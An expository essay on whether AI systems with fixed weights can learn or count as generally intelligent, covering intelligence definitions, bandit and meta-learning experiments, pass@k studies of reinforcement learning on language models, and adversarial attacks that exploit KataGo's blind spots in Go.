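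The measure is less useful for deciding whether a particular system is AGI, because it has no threshold and nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters a great deal here because a planner's detailed knowledge of tax law or human anatomy helps in very complex environments, which count for almost nothing in the score. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially high either, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that a system could not do human work.

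### A gambler with a fixed program

A small gambling problem shows how a fixed program can learn. There are two slot machines, A and B. Each pays a prize on some fraction of plays, and before anyone has played, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The program estimates each machine's win rate as

(wins + 1) / (tries + 2)

and plays the machine with the higher estimate, or A if they are equal.

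The formula follows from Bayes' rule. After 3 wins in 4 tries, the probability of any particular win rate *p* is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*), so the average is

∫*p*⁴(1 − *p*) d*p* / ∫*p*³(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

At first both estimates are 1/2, so the program plays A. If it wins twice, loses once and wins again, its estimate for A goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 3/5 and then 4/6, while its estimate for B stays at 1/2. The record now provides a reason to choose A over B that didn't exist four plays ago, although the program's code hasn't changed. Erasing the record removes that reason by returning the estimate for A to 1/2.

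Averaged over many such pairs of machines, a player who can't use past results wins half the time, whichever machine it picks. A player who knew both rates would always choose the better machine and win two thirds of the time, because the larger of two random fractions is 2/3 on average. Over 100 plays, that is about 67 wins instead of 50. Thinking for longer would not help the first player, because it has no information that distinguishes the machines.

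This program would do just as well with a note of four numbers, the wins and tries on each machine, as with the complete record. Without notes, its performance depends on session length. A player who loses the record after every 100 plays wastes some plays at the start of each session finding out which machine is better, but one who loses it after every play never does better than chance. The no-carry-over case is therefore nearly harmless when sessions are much longer than the time needed to learn, and almost as bad as the no-learning case when they are shorter.

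### Networks that learn with fixed weights

A person wrote the gambler's counting rule, but in 2016 two groups of researchers trained neural networks to learn such rules themselves and then apply them with fixed weights. Both groups used recurrent networks, which pass a set of numbers called activations from each step to the next. The activations change with every input, so they can record what has happened even when the weights are fixed.

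*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used the two-machine problem above, with every win rate equally likely and 100 plays on each pair. On each play, a network of 48 units received its last action, the last reward and the play number. The researchers trained it on 20,000 pairs, then fixed its weights and tested it on 300 new pairs, clearing its activations before each one. The network lost less to wrong choices than two standard hand-designed methods, although a third, the Gittins index, did better still. When the researchers withheld the rewards from its input, the network did no better than chance, like the forgetful gambler. The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training set-ups, so a typical network may have done worse.

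In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues tried larger versions with up to 50 machines. The table gives the average number of prizes over 1,000 problems in some of their settings.

| Machines | Plays | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

(The Gittins index is the best possible strategy only for endless play in which later prizes count for less. Duan and colleagues explain that the published methods mostly aim to keep losses low in the very long run, which leaves a little room to beat them over a fixed number of plays.)

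The network did worse than the Gittins strategy in the hardest setting. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate that strategy, and it performed just as well. A network with fixed weights could therefore carry out the better learning procedure, but training by trial and error had not found it.

The same paper describes networks that explored a random maze and used what they found on later attempts. Their activations carried over between attempts at the same maze, but not between mazes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that such a network explores because training maximises its total reward over several attempts, and information it finds early increases its reward later.

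These networks are an example of the no-carry-over case, because the researchers cleared the activations before each new problem. The experiments refute the claim that a system with fixed weights cannot learn. They do not show that such a system can learn every kind of problem, because the test problems came from the same family as the training problems or a closely related one. A network that has learned how to learn about slot machines, for example, would still be unable to interpret a balance sheet. Wang and colleagues consider this specialization an advantage, since the learned procedure exploits the regularities of its problem family and can be faster than a general method.

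In some networks, the distinction between weights and activations is also unclear. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) describes a network with ordinary "slow" weights, which only training changes, and "fast" weights, which the network updates at every step during use. The fast weights shrink by a tenth at each step, so only about 12% of a stored item remains after 20 steps. An engineer could equally well say that this network's weights change constantly or that its trained weights are fixed and it has a short memory. The relevant facts for the AGI question are how long the information lasts and what the system can do with it.

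### When a fixed rule counts as a learner

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accept that every agent is a fixed rule from histories to actions. They define learning by comparing the agent with a set of simpler agents, which they call a basis. If λ is the agent, *h* the history, and σ a learning rule that picks one member of the basis for each history, then

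λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

The agent always acts like the member that σ has picked, and learning consists of switching between members. An agent is a continual learner relative to a basis if no possible history leads to a point after which it always acts like the same member.

For the gambler, the basis could be the two agents "always play A" and "always play B". The gambler is a continual learner relative to this basis because, however well A has done, a long enough run of losses would make the program switch to B. If we add the gambler's own program to the basis, the gambler acts like one member of the basis from beginning to end, so it no longer counts as a continual learner, even though its behavior has not changed. A thermostat is also a continual learner relative to the basis "always heat" and "never heat".

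Abel and colleagues prove that, with few exceptions, a problem that calls for continual learning under one basis does not under some other basis. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary point of comparison. But they argue that practice narrows the choice, since engineers who build a network of a certain size would naturally take each possible setting of its weights as one member of the basis. Even when the basis is agreed, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent ever settles.

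If the basis is a set of weight settings, a planner with a fixed model stays on one member forever, so it fails in all three readings. If the basis is a set of agents that ignore the past, a planner that keeps notes can qualify as long as new notes keep changing what it does. But a planner that loses everything at the end of each session can also qualify, because it adjusts its behaviour afresh in every session and so never settles, even though it is no better after a year than on the first day. The definition distinguishes agents that keep adjusting from agents that stop, whether or not they accumulate knowledge. People who complain that an AI system cannot learn usually mean that it does not accumulate anything.

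The paper's experiment shows that continued learning helps when the environment changes. The researchers made ten versions of a small grid world with different walls and rewards, and at each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the version would change. One learning program kept updating its estimates at a constant rate, while another gradually reduced its updates to zero. Over 250 runs, the program that kept updating collected more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising. A program that had already mastered a game with fixed rules, such as Go, would lose nothing by ceasing to learn.

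### Skill, or the ability to gain it

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do far more. They lean towards the child, arguing that handling a hard problem at once depends on experience, while solving it eventually may take only a very long series of guesses. They think intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

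Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes this the whole definition. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In outline, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the task departs from what the system has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) gives a simpler version, the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure they require.

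Two programs could each start with prior knowledge worth 50 practice games and reach 90% of expert level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games of practice and the other after 5,000. Dividing skill by prior knowledge plus practice gives 0.9/100 for the first and 0.9/5,050 for the second, so by this measure the first is about 50 times as intelligent on this task, although both play equally well. Chollet divides in this way because developers can make a system good at any number of tasks by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data, while it remains poor at anything they did not prepare it for.

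Under this definition, a no-learning planner gets little credit for what it could already do at release, but it might get some for search. If it receives the rules of a new game and works out a winning strategy from them, it has turned prior knowledge into skill very efficiently, with no practice at all. Chollet compares systems by how well they turn both priors and experience into skill, so search seems to count. But the planner could practice the new game a thousand times without improving. The no-carry-over case can score well, because improvement within a session still counts. Notes would help if they let the system start its next task with more knowledge and so need less practice.

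AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence consists only of gaining skill. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Roger Schank's definition, "Intelligence means getting better over time", and John McCarthy's, which concerns the ability to achieve goals in the world and does not mention improvement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a rare disease is using her intelligence even if she learns nothing from the case, and a definition that counted only learning would exclude most of her work.

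In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang goes further than Chollet and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains his terms. Insufficient knowledge and resources means that the system has limited storage and time, must work in real time, and faces tasks whose content nobody specified before building it. Adaptation means summarising past experience to predict the future, and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Wang's definition concerns effort more than outcome, so a system that does the best it can with what it has is intelligent even if it fails.

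A no-learning planner summarises no past experience, so it fails this definition even if it gets every answer right. It may do better at dividing its resources, for instance by searching longer on hard problems than on easy ones. A planner that carries nothing over between sessions adapts within each one but repeatedly discards experience it could have used. A note-keeping planner comes closest to meeting the definition, because a good note summarises past experience.

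*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Pei Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more in the definition of intelligence, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A planner that performs brilliantly but learns nothing could then get some credit for intelligence. The disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" is for. If it is meant to guide research, as Wang intends, there is good reason to leave out finished skills, because they need no further research, but an employer choosing between two systems would care about those skills.

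### What search can supply

Search makes a chess program strong because the rules of chess already determine the best move in any position, however long it takes to work out. Search doesn't help the forgetful gambler, because no one can tell which of two slot machines is better without playing them. Similarly, the delivery robot couldn't have discovered the new wall from its map.

Information theory has a precise version of this limit, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* everything a system has to go on, including its weights and context, and *Y* anything it computes from *X*. Then

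I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *X* contains no evidence about *W*, the right-hand side is zero and no amount of search can raise the left-hand side above it.

The same branch of mathematics seems to imply that computation never creates information, which would make search nearly worthless even in chess. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that this fits badly with AlphaZero, which learned to play better than any person from the rules of the game, without human examples. The rules and the training procedure are short, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. They argue that the paradox arises because the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom knowing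 the rules of chess is equivalent to knowing everything about chess.

They therefore define information for an observer with a limited time budget *T*. Among all programs *P* that can run within the budget, take the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data *X*, and E stands for the average. The second term is therefore the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once one has the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first part "epiplexity", the structure the observer can extract, and the second "time-bounded entropy", which is whatever still looks random.

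Computation can increase both. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string. If it stretches 128 bits to a million, the classical entropy is still 128 bits, but nearly all of the million bits look random to an observer who cannot break the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the new information is useless for prediction, and they prove that the generator adds almost no epiplexity.

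Their evidence that computation can also create useful structure comes mainly from experiments. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, would look after 48 applications of a simple rule. The rule updated every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They compared three rules that were almost equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run. With the first, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With the second, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. With the third, they kept improving with more training and built up a good deal of structure. So computation can create knowledge that a limited observer can use, but it does not always do so.

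A planner with fixed weights is a limited observer too. Its search can produce proofs, strategies and designs that its model implied but that it could not have stated beforehand, so it can come up with something new. But unlike AlphaZero, which stored what it worked out in its weights, a planner in the no-carry-over case keeps none of its discoveries. This difference matters because epiplexity measures structure that a model has stored. *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes another way learning can save work. One network learns programs for querying a trained world model, which may take much less computation than learning how to act from scratch. A planner that cannot learn cannot improve its queries in this way, even when the model already contains the answers.

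None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, which rules out finding a fact for which the system has no evidence. But a system can often infer a fact it has not directly observed. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from a model and trained it to predict the result of applying a rule. The model's behaviour was consistent with trying every possible combination of hidden cells and ruling out those that conflicted with the visible cells. Ten hidden cells allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow about a million, and the computing power needed for training also rose exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Search can thus replace observation when the system has indirect evidence of a missing fact, but it may require too much computing power to be practical.

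A planner can also plan to gather information. In the gambling problem, a planner following the Gittins index sometimes chooses an unfamiliar machine because of what a play might reveal. The observation is useful only if it affects later choices, and in the no-learning case it can't do so once it is out of view. In a planner with a working memory, search can guide observation and observation can inform search, so the distinction between them matters less for what the planner can eventually achieve.

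### A world larger than the agent

Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue more generally that learning must never stop. Sequoia Capital summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant. "All learning is continual," he says in the interview, where he also describes learning as a central part of the mind. According to the summary, he rates language models at about a quarter of intelligence.

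The argument applies even to a world that never changes. Suppose the world is the curve *y* = *x*² and the agent has only enough memory to store one straight line. Near *x* = 1, the best line is *y* = 2*x* − 1. At *x* = 1.1 this line is wrong by only 0.01, but at *x* = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. The agent therefore has to change its line as it moves, even though the curve stays the same. An agent that could store the whole curve would only need to know its current *x*.

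One objection is that a large enough model might store so much of the world that it could do human-level work without further updates. It would only have to recognise which part of its knowledge applied, which it could do from its context. People are also small compared with the world, and they manage with rough and often outdated approximations, so a planner does not need the best possible approximation to match them.

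Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer a partial reply in *The World Is Bigger!*. Earlier versions of the hypothesis limited the agent's size, which they criticise as potentially ad hoc. They instead place the agent inside the environment. The agent is then constrained whatever its capacity, because even a computer large enough to store everything else would still be part of the world it had to describe. This counts against a perfect fixed model, but it does not show that a fixed model must fall short of people, who are part of the world too.

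A larger model also cannot contain information about events after its training ended. A model released in January has no record of a law passed in June and can at best guess at it. Whatever the model's size, the no-learning case fails wherever the work depends on recent events that the current input does not mention. But the big world hypothesis, as stated, requires only that the agent's approximations change. Sutton and Javed want to change them by updating the weights. A planner that reads the new law and keeps a usable note of it has also changed its approximation. None of these theorems settles whether it can keep doing this for years, as the notes pile up and begin to conflict.

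## Experiments on search over a fixed model

Search cannot supply a fact for which a system has no evidence, but it may help the system use evidence already in its weights. Researchers can measure how much it helps by keeping a trained network fixed and varying only the amount of search. The clearest measurements come from board games, where the rules never change and every game has a clear result.

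### A Go network with and without search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from nothing but the rules. Its finished network can choose a move in two ways. It can play whichever move it rates highest at first sight, or it can use its ratings to guide a search through possible continuations. DeepMind compared the two on the Elo scale, which turns the results of games into ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player should win this share of their games:

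1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the earlier program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network with search would be favored over the network alone by about 200,000 to 1. Nobody could play enough games to check that figure, but search clearly made an enormous difference.

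KataGo, a later program of the same kind, also plays better when it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that its network alone played about as well as a top-100 European player, and that KataGo was much stronger than any human when it searched 4,096 positions before each move.

Search also helped to train these networks. During self-play, KataGo's network learns to imitate the moves its search favored, so it can then find in a single evaluation moves that once took thousands of search steps.

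### One step of tree search

For any position, the network gives the search a probability for each possible move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of positions by repeatedly walking down from the current position, through moves it has already considered, until it reaches a position it has not yet seen. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the result back up the tree. Go programmers call each such round a visit.

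At every position along the way, the program chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average estimated chance of winning over earlier visits to that move, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it, *n*(*a*) is its number of visits, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high *P*(*a*) but few visits, so it keeps the search from settling on one move too early.

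Suppose the program has made 16 visits and is choosing among three moves, with *c* equal to 1.

| Move | *P* | Visits | Average *Q* | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.74 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.43 |

The program follows move B and reaches a new position, in which the opponent has a strong reply. The network estimates the chance of winning from there at 0.10. The average for B falls from 0.56 to (4 × 0.56 + 0.10)/5, or about 0.47, and B's formula value drops to about 0.67. Move A now has the highest value, so the program visits it next. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

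The network's initial estimate for B was too high, and searching one move further corrected it without changing any weights. This worked because the network's estimate for the later position was accurate. If its estimates had also been too high for every position after B, each extra visit would have added another wrong value to the average.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far search can replace training. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied the computing power used for training and for search. Over the range he tested, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A program with 1 unit of training and 150 units of search would be about as strong as one with 10 units of each.

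Training and search can substitute for each other, so a planner that cannot train any further can still improve by searching more. But the developer trains the program once, while the user has to run the search at every move. Hex on a small board is also an unusually favourable case, since the program has a perfect model of the rules and can always determine who has won.

### Many attempts from the same language model

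The simplest way to search with a language model is to ask it the same question many times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it produces different lines of reasoning, and some may be correct even if most are not. Researchers measure the result with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

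A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of about 63% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If the model has zero probability of solving a problem on any attempt, pass@k is zero for every k.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@*k* from a sample of attempts. The estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts from that sample that include at least one correct attempt. If a model makes four attempts and one is correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

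A high pass@*k* is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a proof checker can reject faulty proofs. But if a model gives 99 wrong answers and one right one to a question about a contract, the user may have no way to tell which is right, and taking the most common answer would probably select a wrong one. Pass@*k* therefore measures what a planner could achieve with a perfect judge, which it doesn't have in many areas of work.

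In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 821 hard mathematics problems. It was right 10.2% of the time on a single attempt, but found at least one correct answer to 69.1% of the problems in 256 attempts. On an easier set of 500 problems, the figures were 34.5% and 96.2%. The weights were the same throughout, so testing with a single attempt missed much of what the model could do.

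Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, since the checker looked only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the model had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in a school-level set, and for 5 of 6 from a competition for strong secondary-school students, excluding one unclear case. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the successes. They also point out that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution if *k* were astronomically large, so pass@*k* is informative only when the number of attempts is practical.

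### What further training changes

Yue and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training a language model with reinforcement learning teaches it to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already reach. In the method they examined, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They compared each trained model with its base model, allowing large numbers of attempts per problem, which previous comparisons had mostly not done.

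The next table follows the 7-billion-weight model through training on 2,000 problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

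Training nearly tripled the chance of solving a test problem at the first attempt (pass@1), but the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about 5 points, or roughly 43 problems. Both can happen if training makes the model more reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of about 99%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, pass@1 rises to 42% and pass@256 falls to 70%.

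The same pattern appeared with other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. Of the 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled answers the base model was already likely to give. This test used only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

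They concluded that this kind of training does not create new ways of reasoning, and contrasted it with AlphaGo Zero, whose training kept producing new strategies. A Go program can try moves almost at random and still finish a game, but a language model has far more options at every step, and text that departs far from what it has learned to write is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Learning therefore stays close to what the model could already write. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did raise the whole pass@*k* curve, which suggests that the limit comes from the training method rather than the network.

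### Replies to the study

Several researchers have replied that the method can add abilities under the right conditions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two stages of training. At first the model mostly exploits solutions it already finds easily, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, but prolonged training encourages it to explore and can widen that range. On this view, Yue and colleagues stopped too early. They left open whether much longer training would change their result, so the reply is compatible with their measurements, though not with their broader conclusion.

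Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training commonly makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the natural estimate of the model's chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

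The researchers then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Because every attempt on those training problems had failed, training could only make the failed answers less likely, which made other answers more likely.

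This is good evidence that aggregate scores can hide gains, but weaker evidence that the model acquired something wholly new. A problem with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so an unsolved problem is not necessarily one the model cannot solve. The gains from Chen and colleagues' improved method were also uneven. On three of the four tests, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems on a 30-problem test. They used models of about 7 billion weights and a single training set, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

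Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, under the standard method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, though these are the problems it most needs to learn from. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group of attempts at the same problem, and when all of them fail, every reward equals the average. Cai and colleagues first made up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Over five models, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base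 models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

This gain is larger than the one Chen and colleagues found, but the worked solutions added outside information. That agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model. The result shows that a little outside help at the right point can produce a large gain, but leaves open how far a model could have got alone.

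It is also unclear what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes experiments that use artificial tasks to try to separate single skills from combinations of them. Suppose a proof needs 60 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole proof in about 0.2% of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, it completes the proof about 30% of the time. The model could already do each step, but a user who makes ten attempts would go from rarely getting a complete proof to almost always getting one.

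*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a consensus that the effect of training depends on how close the base model already is to solving a task. If the model sometimes succeeds, training mostly improves its choice among answers, though it may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. This seems a fair reading of experiments that otherwise look contradictory.

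All of these studies change the weights, so none directly tests a planner whose weights stay fixed. Their base-model results still apply to such a planner because they come from repeated sampling alone. A fixed model can contain many solutions that it seldom produces, and search can find them if there is a way to check them. The trained models show the disadvantage of being unable to learn from successes. If a fixed planner solves a type of problem in 1% of attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average each time, however many such problems it has already solved, while a trained model might need two or three.

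### A robot arm

A robot has to search using its model's predictions because it has no perfect rules. The planner of Assran and colleagues, described earlier, reached the target position in every simple reaching trial. Given a single picture of the goal, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%, but for that task people also supplied pictures of intermediate steps.

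The samples were small, and grasping and placing are different tasks, so the difference does not show exactly how much the extra pictures helped. The planner took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, so searching much further ahead would have been slow. Prediction errors also add up over longer sequences.

Camera position caused another problem. The model had to infer from the image which direction each command would move the arm, and it could get this wrong when the camera moved. The researchers tried several positions by hand and kept the one that worked best. A person would notice the arm drifting to the left and compensate after a few attempts. The planner could react to where the arm had ended up, but it could not correct the model's error about direction, so it would make the same mistake with the next movement. More search would not have helped, because the additional predictions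 would have shared the error.

### An opponent that exploits one blind spot

The experiments on KataGo test this kind of failure much more severely. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond, but could not read or alter the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

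The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

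The table gives the adversary's win rates. Wang and colleagues measured the first six, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the last two. From May 2023 onwards, each row shows an adversary trained further against KataGo's new defences.

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | No search | 100% |
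| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, retrained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |

More search helped, but KataGo still lost nearly three quarters of the games even when visits were increased more than 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The win rates at a million visits or more are rough because those tests used only 50 games each. The remaining losses probably occur because tree search averages the network's evaluations until the capture is close enough to appear in the tree, and those evaluations are wrong for this whole class of positions.

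Wang and colleagues had found a cruder trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. They stopped it by adding a rule, in the program around the network, that forbade passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary that relied on the trick then lost all 1,000 of its games. People can therefore remove a weakness from a system without changing its weights if they can state the remedy as a rule. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for the rings, perhaps because recognising when a ring is in danger takes judgment that the network lacks.

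### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo had learned to beat the original adversary, which won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary won nearly half its games with a variation of the attack when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

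Tseng and colleagues tested new attacks on later versions of KataGo. By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on these positions for much longer, but a new adversary still beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added examples of the new attack to the training games. Another adversary, which tended to form larger and longer rings, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits per move but did less well when KataGo searched more.

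Tseng and colleagues then ran a longer contest of their own, with nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo beat every adversary it had played before, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

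These results complicate the case against fixed weights. KataGo was frozen during each match, so the adversary could study it at length and repeat whatever worked. A planner in the no-carry-over case would have the same weakness. But KataGo's developers updated the weights between versions, and the new networks learned to handle the particular rings they had trained against without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a beginner to defend against the attack. A sentence or two of explanation is enough, and after that the size and shape of the ring hardly matter.

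Neither study tested a Go program that adjusts during or between games against the same opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of adjustment as one possible way to make a program robust. Such a program might lose several games to a new trick and then stop losing. That would be enough for most purposes, but only if the program learned quickly and what it learned also worked against variations it had not yet seen.

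### Slow learning and AlphaStar

Some sceptics of early AGI argue that slow learning is a more serious defect than frozen weights. Their favourite example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from records of human games, then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years, by the sceptics' count, before it reached the game's top league. Even a human professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for a total of about 23 years, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

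The comparison is inexact because it sets one person's practice against the combined play of many versions of a program. It also leaves out what the person learned from coaches, friends and other players' games, and from a lifetime of using tools, maps and plans outside the game. AlphaStar's 60,000 years also passed in weeks, because many copies played at once. When a simulator can supply unlimited practice, slow learning uses more electricity but has few other drawbacks. It matters much more in work where experience is scarce, such as negotiating a merger, which a firm can't repeat 10,000 times to find out what works.

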